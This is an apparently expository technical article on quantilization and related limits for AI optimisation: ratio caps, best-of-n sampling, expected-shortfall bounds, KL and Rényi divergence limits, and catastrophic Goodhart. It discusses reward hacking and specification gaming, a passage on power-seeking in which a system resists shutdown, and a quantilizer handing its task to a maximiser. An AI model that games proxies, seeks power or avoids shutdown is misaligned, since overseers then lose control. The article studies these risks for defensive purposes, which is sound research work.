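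Even the divergence limit restricts only an average, so on its own it could permit a small chance of ruin. With φ(x) = x ln x and a benchmark of 1, losing everything counts as 1, so a 0.1% chance of it adds 0.001 to the divergence, about the same as falling 4.4% short in every state. In the model, the utility function rules out a payoff of exactly zero because marginal utility is infinite there, but payoffs close to zero remain possible.

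Pesenti and Nguyen (2026), in *Outperforming a Benchmark with α-Bregman Wasserstein divergence*, add a separate weight for falling behind the benchmark. They call this weight α, but it is written w here to distinguish it from the tolerance α above. They multiply the penalty by 1 − w where the portfolio is below its benchmark and by w where it is above. At w = 0.25, a shortfall counts three times as much as a gain with the same unweighted penalty. Unlike the curvature of φ, the weight makes this distinction at every level of the benchmark. They assume a complete market and require the portfolio to be comonotonic with its benchmark, so that falling behind at some rank means falling behind in an actual state.

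The investor also has a hard floor, set at a chosen proportion of the benchmark's final wealth. Only wealth above the floor has value to the investor, and ending below it has infinitely negative utility. If the proportion is 80%, no saving can justify any chance of ending more than 20% behind the benchmark. Above the floor, the weighted divergence limits the average deviation. As w approaches zero, gains stop counting towards that limit. With φ(x) = x², it then becomes a limit on the expected squared shortfall against the benchmark, which is the nuclear operator's constraint with a squared loss function.

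## Quantilization and what it guarantees

The portfolio limits all require knowing the size of the loss in each state of the world. Designers of an AI system may not know which actions are harmful, let alone how harmful they are. They can still use quantilization if they have a reference policy whose average harm they can accept and a way to sample from it.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper at AAAI's 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

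### Definition and sampling

A q-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from those actions in the reference's proportions. For the coding agent at q = 10%, the novel action has the highest proxy reward but zero probability under the reference, so the quantilizer never chooses it. The top 10% consists of the ruinous 1% and the careless 9%, which scale up tenfold to probabilities of 10% and 90%.

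The cut-off can fall in the middle of an action, or of several actions with the same proxy reward. Let G(a) be the reference's probability of doing something with a strictly higher proxy reward than a, and T(a) its probability of doing something with the same proxy reward, including a itself. The quantilizer takes action a with probability

- γ(a)/q if G(a) + T(a) ≤ q,
- 0 if G(a) ≥ q,
- (γ(a)/q) × (q − G(a))/T(a) otherwise.

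The last line divides whatever remains of q among the tied actions in proportion to their reference probabilities. At q = 5%, for instance, the ruinous action uses one percentage point and four of the nine careless percentage points fill the rest, so the quantilizer takes the ruinous action 20% of the time and acts carelessly the other 80%.

| q | Ordinary | Careless | Ruinous | Mean proxy reward | Mean true cost | Reference's cost × 1/q |
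|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.11 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 50% | 80% | 18% | 2% | 1.22 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.1 | 109 | 118 |
| 5% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.2 | 208 | 236 |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 | 1,000 | 1,180 |

One can sample from a quantilizer without listing every action. The first step is to draw many actions from the reference, score them, and estimate the cut-off score. The second is to draw fresh actions until one is accepted. An action that scores above the cut-off is always accepted, and one that scores exactly the cut-off is accepted with probability (q − G)/T, where G and T are the probabilities that a draw from the reference scores above the cut-off and exactly at it. Each draw is accepted with probability q, so the search takes 1/q draws on average. A thousand draws may be practical for a short answer but far too many for a month-long plan.

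A simpler procedure draws N actions from γ, keeps the best qN and picks one of those uniformly at random. This only approximates the quantilizer, because the cut-off varies from sample to sample, but it satisfies the same ratio cap exactly. On average, Nγ(a) of the draws are action a, and each draw is picked with probability at most 1/(qN), so the procedure picks a with probability at most Nγ(a)/(qN) = γ(a)/q.

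### The bound on cost

No line of the definition gives an action more than γ(a)/q. This is obvious for the first two, and in the third the factor (q − G)/T is less than 1. Writing Q for the quantilizer's policy, we have Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Now take any cost c that is never negative, multiply both sides by c(a) and add up:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has an expected cost of at most 10 times the reference's, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so the bound holds for all harms at once, including those that nobody has measured or thought of.

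The coding agent comes close to the bound at every q in the table because its proxy ranks actions from most to least harmful. With this ranking, the true cost at each q is the reference's expected shortfall at that tail fraction, which gives a sharper bound than 1/q times the mean. If the proxy had ranked the ordinary action first, the 10% quantilizer would always have taken it, at a cost of 1.

Designers can also use the bound to choose q. If the reference's expected cost is at most C and they can accept an expected cost of up to L, they can set q = C/L. Estimating C is hard because it is an average over rare events.

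### Why no other policy does better

By Taylor's optimality theorem, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of all policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's for every non-negative cost function.

Any policy π with this guarantee must obey the ratio cap. The designers don't know the true cost, so it could fall entirely on any single action a. If the cost is 1 for a and 0 for every other action, the expected cost is π(a) under the policy and γ(a) under the reference, so the guarantee requires π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

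It remains to compare policies that obey the cap. Let U be the proxy reward and M the quantilizer's cut-off. Both policies' probabilities add up to 1, so the quantilizer's advantage in mean proxy reward is

Σ (Q(a) − π(a)) × (U(a) − M).

Above the cut-off, Q(a) is as large as the cap allows, so both factors are non-negative. Below it, Q(a) is zero and neither factor is positive. At the cut-off, the second factor is zero. Every term is therefore at least zero, so π can't have a higher mean than Q. The quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows before moving to lower-scoring ones, just as the worst-case reweighting in the dual form of expected shortfall starts with the worst outcomes.

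The theorem is for designers who know the reference's average cost but nothing else about which actions are harmful. Designers who know more can do better. For example, if the coding agent's designers knew enough to forbid deleting data, a 10% quantilizer over the remaining actions would have an expected cost of about 9 instead of 109.

### Choosing the best of n samples

Few developers run anything called a quantilizer, but many use a close relative. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same request and a reward model, trained to predict people's ratings, picks the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact probabilities when no two answers have the same score. Let F be the probability that one draw from the reference scores no higher than answer a, and F⁻ the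 probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns a with probability

Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ,

which is the probability that all n draws score no higher than a, minus the probability that they all score lower. The difference factorises into F − F⁻, which is γ(a), times a sum of n terms that are each at most 1. The probability is therefore at most nγ(a), so best-of-n obeys a ratio cap of n and the cost bound follows as before, with n in place of 1/q.

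An even shorter argument is that the system can't return a unless at least one of the n draws is a, and the probability of that is at most nγ(a). The cap holds however the system chooses among the draws, even if the reward model always gives the highest score to the most harmful answer.

With n = 10, the coding agent takes the ruinous action 9.6% of the time, the careless one 55.6% and the ordinary one 34.9%. Its mean true cost is 101.5 and its mean proxy reward is 1.75. The 10% quantilizer has the same cap but a higher mean proxy reward, 2.1, as the optimality theorem requires. Its mean true cost is also higher, at 109.

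The two policies differ much more in KL divergence. The quantilizer's is log 10, or 2.30, because it raises the probability of every action it keeps by the full factor of ten. Best-of-n's is 0.90 for the coding agent, with n = 10. Researchers had commonly used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.40, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to the Rényi divergences, a family that gives large density ratios more weight as its order rises. As the order goes to infinity, the bound approaches log n, the logarithm of the ratio cap.

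Beirami and colleagues find that, for n below 1,000, best-of-n achieves very good trade-offs between KL divergence and its win rate against the reference. But at n = 1,000, the cap allows an action with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference to reach one in a thousand. The cap also applies only to best-of-n sampling itself. Some developers train a new model to imitate best-of-n answers, which avoids drawing n answers each time, but the proof does not cover the new model's mistakes.

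### When the proxy misses benefits as well as harms

The cost bound assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only be bad. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. Carey writes the true reward as U + I, where U is the proxy and I is an unknown *implicit reward* that may be positive or negative. Carey assumes only that I averages at least −k under the reference, which here comes from human demonstrations. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but should then show it in the demonstrations.

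Suppose that I is never more than some number c. Then c − I is never negative, and the cost bound applies to it. Its mean under the reference is at most c + k, so its mean under the quantilizer is at most (c + k)/q. Rearranging gives Carey's guarantee for the expected true reward:

E[U + I] ≥ E[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q,

with all the expectations taken under the quantilizer. When c is zero, this is Taylor's result. The last term can be large. With q = 10% and k = 1, the implicit reward averages at least −10 if there are no hidden benefits, but if an action can have a hidden benefit of up to 5, the guarantee drops to −55. The demonstrations' good average may conceal much worse actions, and a quantilizer may keep these while it discards the good ones.

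Carey proves that no other policy has a better guarantee in this setting. A policy has no guarantee at all if it takes even one action absent from the demonstrations. Many systems that combine imitation with optimisation have this problem when actions form a continuum, because they settle on a single best action, to which the demonstrations give zero probability.

If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is not, quantilization loses its advantage. When I is never below −c, always taking the highest-scoring action guarantees the maximum of U minus c, while copying the demonstrations guarantees their mean proxy reward minus k. The larger of these guarantees is the best available. (Carey's theorem, as stated, puts every policy below both values, which contradicts the first guarantee, but the proof works for the larger value.) A quantilizer may drop the actions that carry the hidden benefits,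 and its worst case is then no better than its own mean proxy reward minus c.

If hidden harms and hidden benefits both have no limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. For example, suppose engineers rush half their releases and review the other half slowly. Each rushed release does hidden damage of 1,000 and each slow review brings a hidden benefit of 1,000, so the average is zero. A proxy that rewards speed leads a 50% quantilizer to rush every release and lose 1,000 each time. Multiplying both numbers by a million leaves the engineers' average at zero but makes the quantilizer's loss a million times larger. MIRI lists this among the method's known weaknesses, along with poor behaviour in repeated decisions.

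The guarantee therefore suits tasks where the proxy captures nearly all the good an action can do. Fixing a program so that it passes its tests may be such a task, but running a company probably isn't, because scores miss much of what its staff do well.

### Carey's experiments and later tests

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games, each with a proxy reward that an optimiser could exploit.

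| Game | Recorded episodes | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

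Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the top fraction q of human episodes, ranked by proxy reward. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the episodes and with a reinforcement-learning agent trained on the proxy, using five random seeds for the imitators and quantilizers. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement-learning agents in all three games, although no theorem supports most of these comparisons.

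The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous. The paper's text also gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, while its figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, so the one clear win over imitation is outside the range given in the text.

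The quantilizer did best in Hopper, although the theory would lead us to expect its best result in Video Pinball, the only game where it has a guarantee. The guarantee applies there because the penalty can never be positive, which gives the implicit reward an upper limit. This result doesn't refute the theorems, because they concern the worst implicit reward consistent with the demonstrations, and each game has only one implicit reward. In Hopper, the people who leaned forward more also tended to play better, so filtering by the proxy selected good episodes.

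The networks were also not strictly quantilizers. Carey notes that they learned from samples and could only approximate the right distribution. With q = 0.01, the Video Pinball network would have had about four episodes to learn from. In Hopper, the players pushed each joint fully one way, fully the other, or not at all, but the network averaged its predictions and could apply a partial push that no player had used. The density ratio for such a push is infinite, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The experiments therefore test imitation of filtered data more than they test the ratio cap.

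Later tests have mostly been of methods related to quantilization. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) combines filtering with estimates of how much reward will follow each action, and tests the result on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for reinforcement learning. The estimates can be wrong, but the reward is the one the benchmark is meant to measure, so this tests the effect of prediction errors more than the effect of a bad objective.

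Work on best-of-n comes closer to Taylor's problem. Yu et al. (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observe that a reward model may be accurate only on typical answers. They lower the scores of unusual answers before choosing one, and find that this substantially reduces reward hacking. Aminian et al. (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, study a softer rule that doesn't always choose the top-scoring answer. It also reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor. Both methods return one of n draws, so the cap of n still holds. They improve the choice within the cap, which matters because the cap alone allows a good deal of harm.

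### Objections and replies

The bound is a multiple of the reference's expected cost, so it is useless if that cost is already unacceptable. The obvious reference for a modern system is a language model trained on human behaviour, which makes mistakes that people don't. Suppose the coding agent's reference is a model that copies the engineers well but takes the novel action once in 10,000 tries, a difference that few tests of the imitation would detect. This adds 10 to the reference's expected cost of 11.8. Since the novel action has the highest proxy reward, a 10% quantilizer takes it once in 1,000 tries, which adds 100 to its own expected cost.

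Taylor's supporters can reply that trusting a distribution on average is still easier than vetting every action in it. This is true when people have long experience of the reference's behaviour and the model reproduces that behaviour closely, including its rare actions. The reference must also contain something worth selecting. If it solves a hard problem once in a trillion tries, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a trillion to solve it reliably, and the cost bound is then useless.

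Choosing q is also difficult, because a smaller q can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Suppose the reference's actions have proxy rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the top 0.01% also cause a hidden harm that subtracts 50 from the true reward. Copying the reference gives a mean true reward of 0.495. At q = 10%, the mean proxy reward is 0.95 and the mean true reward is 0.90. At q = 1%, the proxy reward rises to 0.995, but the true reward falls back to 0.495. At q = 0.1%, the proxy reward is 0.9995 and the true reward is about −4. Designers watching the proxy reward would see an improvement at every step, and a short trial may not include any of the harmful actions.

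*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies the same process in general, examining how the true goal changes among the cases that score highest on the proxy as the selected fraction shrinks to zero. The result depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the proxy's error. Selection keeps helping if the goal has the heavier tail, but as the error's tail becomes heavier, selection stops helping and eventually does harm. Telling these cases apart requires data on the most extreme errors.

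*soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting q from a generalisation bound instead of tuning it by hand. Such a bound is a statistical limit on how wrong a learned proxy can be on cases it hasn't seen. This at least removes the temptation to keep lowering q little by little, but the bound has to cover rare, enormous errors. In the example above, 10,000 randomly chosen actions have a 37% chance of including none of the harmful ones. If they include none, a bound computed from them would need some other basis for allowing for a cost of 50.

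A more theoretical objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximiser whose output is limited to a few bits. If a long series of draws from the reference is numbered in order, naming one of the first 1/q takes log₂(1/q) bits, or about 10 bits at q = 0.1%. A maximiser that can send only that many bits will name the best of these draws, which is about as good as a q-quantilizer's choice. Critics conclude that quantilization adds little to the old idea of restricting an AI's output, an approach many safety researchers consider inadequate.

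The equivalence holds only up to a constant number of bits, and an extra 20 bits corresponds to a factor of a million in probability. The number of bits measures how much selection takes place, but the safety comes from the reference that the bits select from. If the reference is a random computer program, a short dangerous program may be fairly likely. If it is a careful engineer, ten bits can make a one-in-a-billion action at most about a thousand times more likely, which is still only one in a million.

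The same distinction helps interpret results about power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) concerns decision rules whose choices can be redirected by changing their goals. Suppose a system can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, the chance that the top-ranked outcome requires staying on is two in three. This chance rises if staying on makes more outcomes available. The paper's results cover quantilizers as well as maximisers, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the same definition of a quantilizer among its decision rules.

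The application of that definition, however, uses a reference that gives every outcome the same probability, so the reference already stays on two times out of three. If the reference instead accepted shutdown 98% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 1/3 could stay on at most 6% of the time, whatever its goal. Quantilization limits how far a system can go beyond a reference that rarely seeks power, but it doesn't discourage power-seeking by itself.

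A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximiser. MIRI answers that the quantilizer will avoid this if the reference makes such delegation very unlikely. That condition is plausible for a reference based on office clerks, but less so for one based on software engineers, whose job includes writing and running optimisers.

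## How the two bounds are related mathematically

In the coding example, the 10% quantilizer has a mean true cost of 109, and the reference policy's expected shortfall at a tail fraction of 10% is also 109. The two figures are related because a ratio cap permits the same probability distributions over which the dual form of expected shortfall takes its worst case. The reference policy's expected shortfall is therefore the exact worst-case mean cost under the cap, and it is usually lower than the 1/q bound.

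Costs now come from more than one policy, so ES_β(c; π) denotes the expected shortfall of the cost c when actions come from the policy π.

### The worst case under a ratio cap

Every policy with a ratio cap of 1/q is one of the reweightings in the dual form at tail fraction q, and every such reweighting is a policy with that cap. Therefore

max of E_π[c] over all policies π with ratio cap 1/q = ES_q(c; γ).

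In finance the reweighted probabilities are used only to compute a number, but here they are a policy that a system could follow. Herdegen and Munari's proof covers every loss with a finite mean, so the equality doesn't require a finite list of actions.

The older bound was 1/q times the reference's mean cost. To compare the two, split that mean into the part that comes from the worst fraction q of cases and the part that comes from the rest. Expected shortfall is the first part divided by q, so

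E_γ[c]/q − ES_q(c; γ) = (contribution of the other cases to the mean)/q.

If costs are never negative, the right-hand side is never negative either, and it is zero exactly when the reference causes no cost outside its worst fraction q. For the coding agent at q = 10%, the other 90% of cases contribute 0.9 to the mean, which accounts for the gap of 0.9/0.1 = 9 between 118 and 109. If ordinary actions had zero cost, both bounds would be 109. So the 1/q bound equals the expected-shortfall bound when the reference causes harm less than a fraction q of the time and no cost otherwise, which is the sort of harm quantilization was meant for. For common harms, the 1/q bound can be very loose. If every action costs 1, the bound at q = 10% is 10, but no policy can cost more than 1.

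The equality also holds for negative costs, where the 1/q bound fails. Suppose an ordinary fix has a benefit of 5, or a cost of −5. The reference's mean cost is then 6.4, so the bound for a 10% quantilizer is 64, but the quantilizer's cost is still 109. Expected shortfall gives the right figure because it averages only the tail and leaves out the benefits outside it. Carey's guarantee for proxies that miss benefits as well as harms follows from the same equality. If the hidden cost averages at most k under the reference and no hidden benefit exceeds b, the expected shortfall at q is highest when every case outside the tail has the full benefit b. The tail average is then (k + (1 − q)b)/q, which is the amount Carey subtracts from the proxy reward.

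Taylor's optimality theorem still holds when the sharper bound replaces the original one. If action a costs 1 and every other action costs 0, the reference's expected shortfall at q is the smaller of γ(a)/q and 1. A policy's expected cost is then its probability of choosing a, so only capped policies, which choose each action a with probability at most γ(a)/q, meet the sharper bound for every possible cost.

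### The tail of a capped policy

So far the result is about a capped policy's mean cost. Its own expected shortfall has a similar bound:

ES_β(c; π) ≤ ES_βq(c; γ).

To prove this, take any reweighting of π that multiplies no probability by more than 1/β. Each probability under π is at most 1/q times the reference's, so each reweighted probability is at most 1/(βq) times the reference's. The reweighted distribution is therefore among those over which the right-hand side takes its maximum.

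The 10% quantilizer for the coding agent reaches this bound. Its expected shortfall is 208 at a tail fraction of 50% and 1,000 at 10%, and the reference has the same values at 5% and 1%. Best-of-10 sampling has the same cap but doesn't always choose the top-ranked action, so its expected shortfall is a little lower, at about 957 for a tail fraction of 10%.

This makes a quantilizer's tail hard to check in advance, since the designer needs to know about even rarer outcomes of the reference policy. The worst 5% of a 0.01-quantilizer's actions can come from the worst 0.05% of the reference's actions, or one in 2,000. A sample of 10,000 reference actions would contain about five of these.

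### Quantilization as a statistical test

Quantilization, like quantile hedging, is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma on the best test for a given rate of false alarms. For a policy π with ratio cap 1/q, define

φ(a) = q × π(a)/γ(a).

The number φ(a) lies between 0 and 1 and is the probability of accepting action a when one draws candidates from the reference γ and accepts or discards each in turn. Since the probabilities in π add up to 1, the mean of φ under γ, which is the overall chance of accepting a draw, is q. The policy's mean proxy reward is the mean of φ × U under γ, divided by q.

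In testing terms, the null hypothesis is that an action came from γ, and accepting the action as a candidate means rejecting that hypothesis. The false-alarm rate is q. For the alternative, take a distribution proportional to γ(a) × U(a). (If some proxy rewards are negative, add a constant to all of them, which raises every policy's mean by the same amount.) The chance of detection is then proportional to the policy's mean proxy reward, and the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities is proportional to U. By the lemma, the best test therefore accepts the actions with the highest proxy reward until the false-alarm rate reaches q. In Bouchard's version, the test also randomises at the cut-off, just as a quantilizer divides its remaining probability among tied actions.

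| | Quantile hedging | Quantilization | Worst case in expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one selects | States to cover | Actions to keep | Outcomes to put in the tail |
| What limits the selection | The budget | A fraction q of the reference's probability | The tail fraction |
| Ranking | Success probability per unit of cost | Proxy reward | Cost |

A quantilizer and the tail in expected shortfall thus differ only in how they rank actions. The quantilizer is the worst policy the cap permits if proxy reward and true cost rank actions in the same order, and the best if they rank them in opposite orders. With an ordinary proxy, it will be somewhere in between.

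The lemma also extends to convex risk measures, a class that includes expected shortfall. In *The Neyman-Pearson lemma for convex expectations*, Sun and Ji (2019) replace the two probabilities in the classical problem with such measures. Under mild conditions, the best test is still a classical one between two fixed probability distributions, but finding those distributions is part of the problem.

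### Cost, cost gap and density ratio

It matters which quantity an expected-shortfall limit applies to. The obvious choice is the policy's cost, c. A limit L then means ES_β(c; π) ≤ L, which requires measuring the cost of every action the policy might take.

Another option is the *cost gap*, the policy's cost minus the reference's cost in the same situation. This is the closest equivalent of a hedger's shortfall against a benchmark. Suppose human engineers lose 100 on 5% of projects and nothing on the others, while a new agent loses 100 on a different 5%. At a tail fraction of 5%, both have an expected shortfall of 100, so a limit on cost alone would show no change. The cost gap has an expected shortfall of 100, because customers whose projects used to be safe now bear the losses. A limit on the gap also controls the cost itself. The policy's cost is the reference's cost plus the gap, and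 the expected shortfall of a sum is at most the sum of the expected shortfalls, so

ES_β(policy's cost) ≤ ES_β(reference's cost) + ES_β(gap).

With random policies, however, the gap depends on how their actions are paired. Take an agent that copies the reference exactly in the four-action example. If the two always draw the same action, the gap is zero. If they draw independently, the agent sometimes does something ruinous when the engineer would have done something ordinary, and the gap's expected shortfall at 10% is 106. The worst pairing gives 108. *Maximum Spectral Measures of Risk with given Risk Factor Marginal Distributions* (2020) studies this kind of worst case, where the distribution of each risk is known but their joint distribution is not. Comparing the two policies' mean costs in each situation would avoid the ambiguity, but a mean can hide the rare ruinous actions that the limit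 was meant to catch.

The remaining option needs no costs at all. Apply the limit to the logarithm of the density ratio,

log( π(a)/γ(a) ), with a drawn from π.

At a tail fraction of 100%, the expected shortfall of the log density ratio is its mean, which is the KL divergence. As the tail fraction shrinks towards zero, expected shortfall approaches the largest log density ratio. A limit of ln 10 therefore caps the KL divergence at ln 10 when the tail fraction is 100%, and caps the density ratio at 10 in the limit as the tail fraction approaches zero. Expected shortfall never falls as the tail fraction shrinks, so the same limit becomes stricter.

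### From KL divergence to the ratio cap

The difference is enormous for rare events. Let the reference cause some disaster with probability ε = 10⁻⁹, and let the new policy cause it with probability p. The cheapest way to do this is to raise the probability of every disastrous action by the same factor and lower the others by the same factor. The log density ratio is then ln(p/ε) for the disaster and ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)), slightly below zero, for everything else. If p is at most β, the disaster fits inside the tail, and the expected shortfall of the log density ratio is

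( p × ln(p/ε) + (β − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ) / β.

Setting this equal to ln 10, or about 2.30, and solving for p gives the highest probability of disaster that the limit permits. With β = 1, the formula is the KL divergence.

| Limit of ln 10 applied to | Highest probability of the disaster | Multiple of the reference's |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 13% | 130 million |
| ES of log density ratio at 5% | 0.73% | 7.3 million |
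| ES of log density ratio at 1% | 0.16% | 1.6 million |
| ES of log density ratio at one in a million | 0.000039% | 390 |
| Largest log density ratio (ratio cap of 10) | 0.000001% | 10 |

For this event, the expected-shortfall limit matches the ratio cap when the tail fraction is 10⁻⁸ or less. At a tail fraction of 5%, a conventional choice in finance, the expected-shortfall limit is about 18 times as strict as the KL limit but still permits a disaster once in 137 decisions.

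The KL limit is so weak because the penalty for an event grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If the reference caused the disaster a billion times less often, with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, the probability permitted by the same KL limit would fall only by about half, to 6%.

Rényi divergences provide another route between the same endpoints. The divergence of order s, for s above 1, is

D_s(π ‖ γ) = log( E_γ[(π/γ)^s] ) / (s − 1).

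The Rényi divergence of order s of the policy from the reference approaches the KL divergence as s falls to 1 and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as s grows. Suppose the reference causes a disaster once in a billion decisions and the divergence is limited to ln 10. At order 2, the limit permits the policy to cause the disaster about once in 10,500 decisions. At order 10, it permits about 63 times the reference's rate.

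Each of these limits has a corresponding risk measure, as the ratio cap has expected shortfall. The worst mean cost within a KL limit is called the entropic value at risk. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) reviews a family of measures that replace the KL limit with a Rényi limit, and *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) shows that, for orders above 1, the family runs from expected shortfall to entropic value at risk. For the coding agent's reference policy, the worst mean cost is about 640 under a KL limit of ln 10 and 109 under the ratio cap of 10.

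### Why only the ratio cap holds for heavy-tailed costs

In the four-action example, costs have a maximum. Some harms have no obvious maximum, and their distribution may be *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of a cost above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose the reference causes a cost above t with probability 1/t², for every t of at least 1, so its mean cost is 2. Suppose also that a policy raises the probability of costs above some threshold by as much as a limit of ln 10 allows.

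| Threshold | Reference's probability of exceeding it | Mean cost under the KL limit | Mean cost under the 5% ES limit on log density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 408 | 27 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 189,000 | 10,300 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 122 million | 6.5 million |

There is no largest threshold, so neither limit bounds the mean cost. Under a ratio cap of 10, the worst policy has a mean cost of 6.3, which is the reference's expected shortfall at 10%.

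The same thing happens for any heavy-tailed cost and any positive tail fraction β. Let ε be the reference's probability of a cost above t, and suppose the policy raises it to p = βL/ln(1/ε), where L is the limit. For large t, p is below β. The expected shortfall of the log density ratio is then at most p × ln(1/ε)/β, which equals L, so the policy complies. Its mean cost is at least p × t, or βL × t/ln(1/ε). Because the tail is heavy, ln(1/ε) eventually grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so this lower bound goes to infinity as t grows. A smaller β reduces the bound proportionally but doesn't stop it from growing. The argument fails under the ratio cap, because p can be at most ε/q and the expected cost at most 1/q times the reference's mean.

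A limit on the expected shortfall of true cost bounds the mean, because the mean cannot exceed the average over the worst tail. But applying this limit requires measuring rare, enormous harms correctly. A system with finitely many possible outputs has a largest possible cost, so "unbounded" means in practice that the limit barely tightens the bound this maximum already gives.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, brought this weakness of KL divergence to the attention of researchers who train language models. Their theorem is about rewards, but the same mathematics applies to costs. They start with a heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, raise the total probability above a threshold t from ε to k/t, for a constant k, and scale the rest down. Every outcome above t is worth more than t, so the mean rises by at least about k when t is large. The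 KL divergence is at most roughly (k/t) × ln(1/ε), which goes to zero as t grows because the tail is heavy. Since k can be any number, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, such a policy can have a huge proxy reward and be no better than the model that training started from. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The optimisation is wasted, but it leads to disaster only if true costs are also heavy-tailed and the proxy rewards the actions that cause them.

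Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the quantity is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence does limit its mean, and the change in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does. To see which kind of tail reward models have, they scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with the larger of the two. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but one of those for random sequences was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high scores, but found none that would let a policy gain much average reward at a small KL divergence. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

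This evidence is somewhat reassuring, but it covers two small models from several years ago and a search over a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light tails are also not enough by themselves, because the theorem guaranteeing good outcomes under a KL penalty assumes that the proxy's errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. In earlier experiments, true quality fell as optimisation continued, which would not happen with independent, light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain the success of training on human feedback.

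More recent work replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, consider rewards for which the chance of a deviation above t is at most about exp(−t^θ), up to scale. These rewards are heavy-tailed when θ is below 1. They prove that a policy's mean reward exceeds the reference policy's by at most a constant plus a term that grows like the Rényi divergence, of any order above 1, to the power 1/θ. At θ = 1/2, for example, doubling a large divergence roughly quadruples the bound. The gain is therefore finite under any fixed limit on the Rényi divergence. The same theorem bounds the rise in mean cost when cost is substituted for reward.

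They also find the policy that maximises reward r within a limit on the Rényi divergence of order s. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow always taking a top-scoring action, the density ratio is proportional to

((r − t)⁺)^(1/(s − 1))

for some cut-off t. At order 2 the ratio rises in a straight line above the cut-off. As the order grows, the exponent falls towards zero, so all actions above the cut-off get nearly the same ratio, and in the limit the policy is a quantilizer. At the other end, as s falls to 1, the policy approaches the exponential weighting that a KL limit produces.

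The theorem does not cover power laws, whose tails are heavier than exp(−t^θ) for every θ. Suppose the reference's probability of a cost above t is t^(−1.5), so that the mean cost is 3 and the variance is infinite. An order-2 Rényi limit of ln 10 lets a policy raise the chance of a cost above 10¹² from 10⁻¹⁸ to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which adds 9,000 to the mean cost. This increase grows without bound as the threshold rises, whereas a ratio cap of 10 keeps the mean cost below 14. For every finite order, there is some cost distribution with a finite mean for which a Rényi limit does not bound the policy's mean cost, so a designer who uses such a limit is making an assumption about the tail. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Tailoring to the Tails*, recommend making this kind of assumption explicit by first specifying a reference distribution with the desired tail and then deriving the risk measure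 from it.

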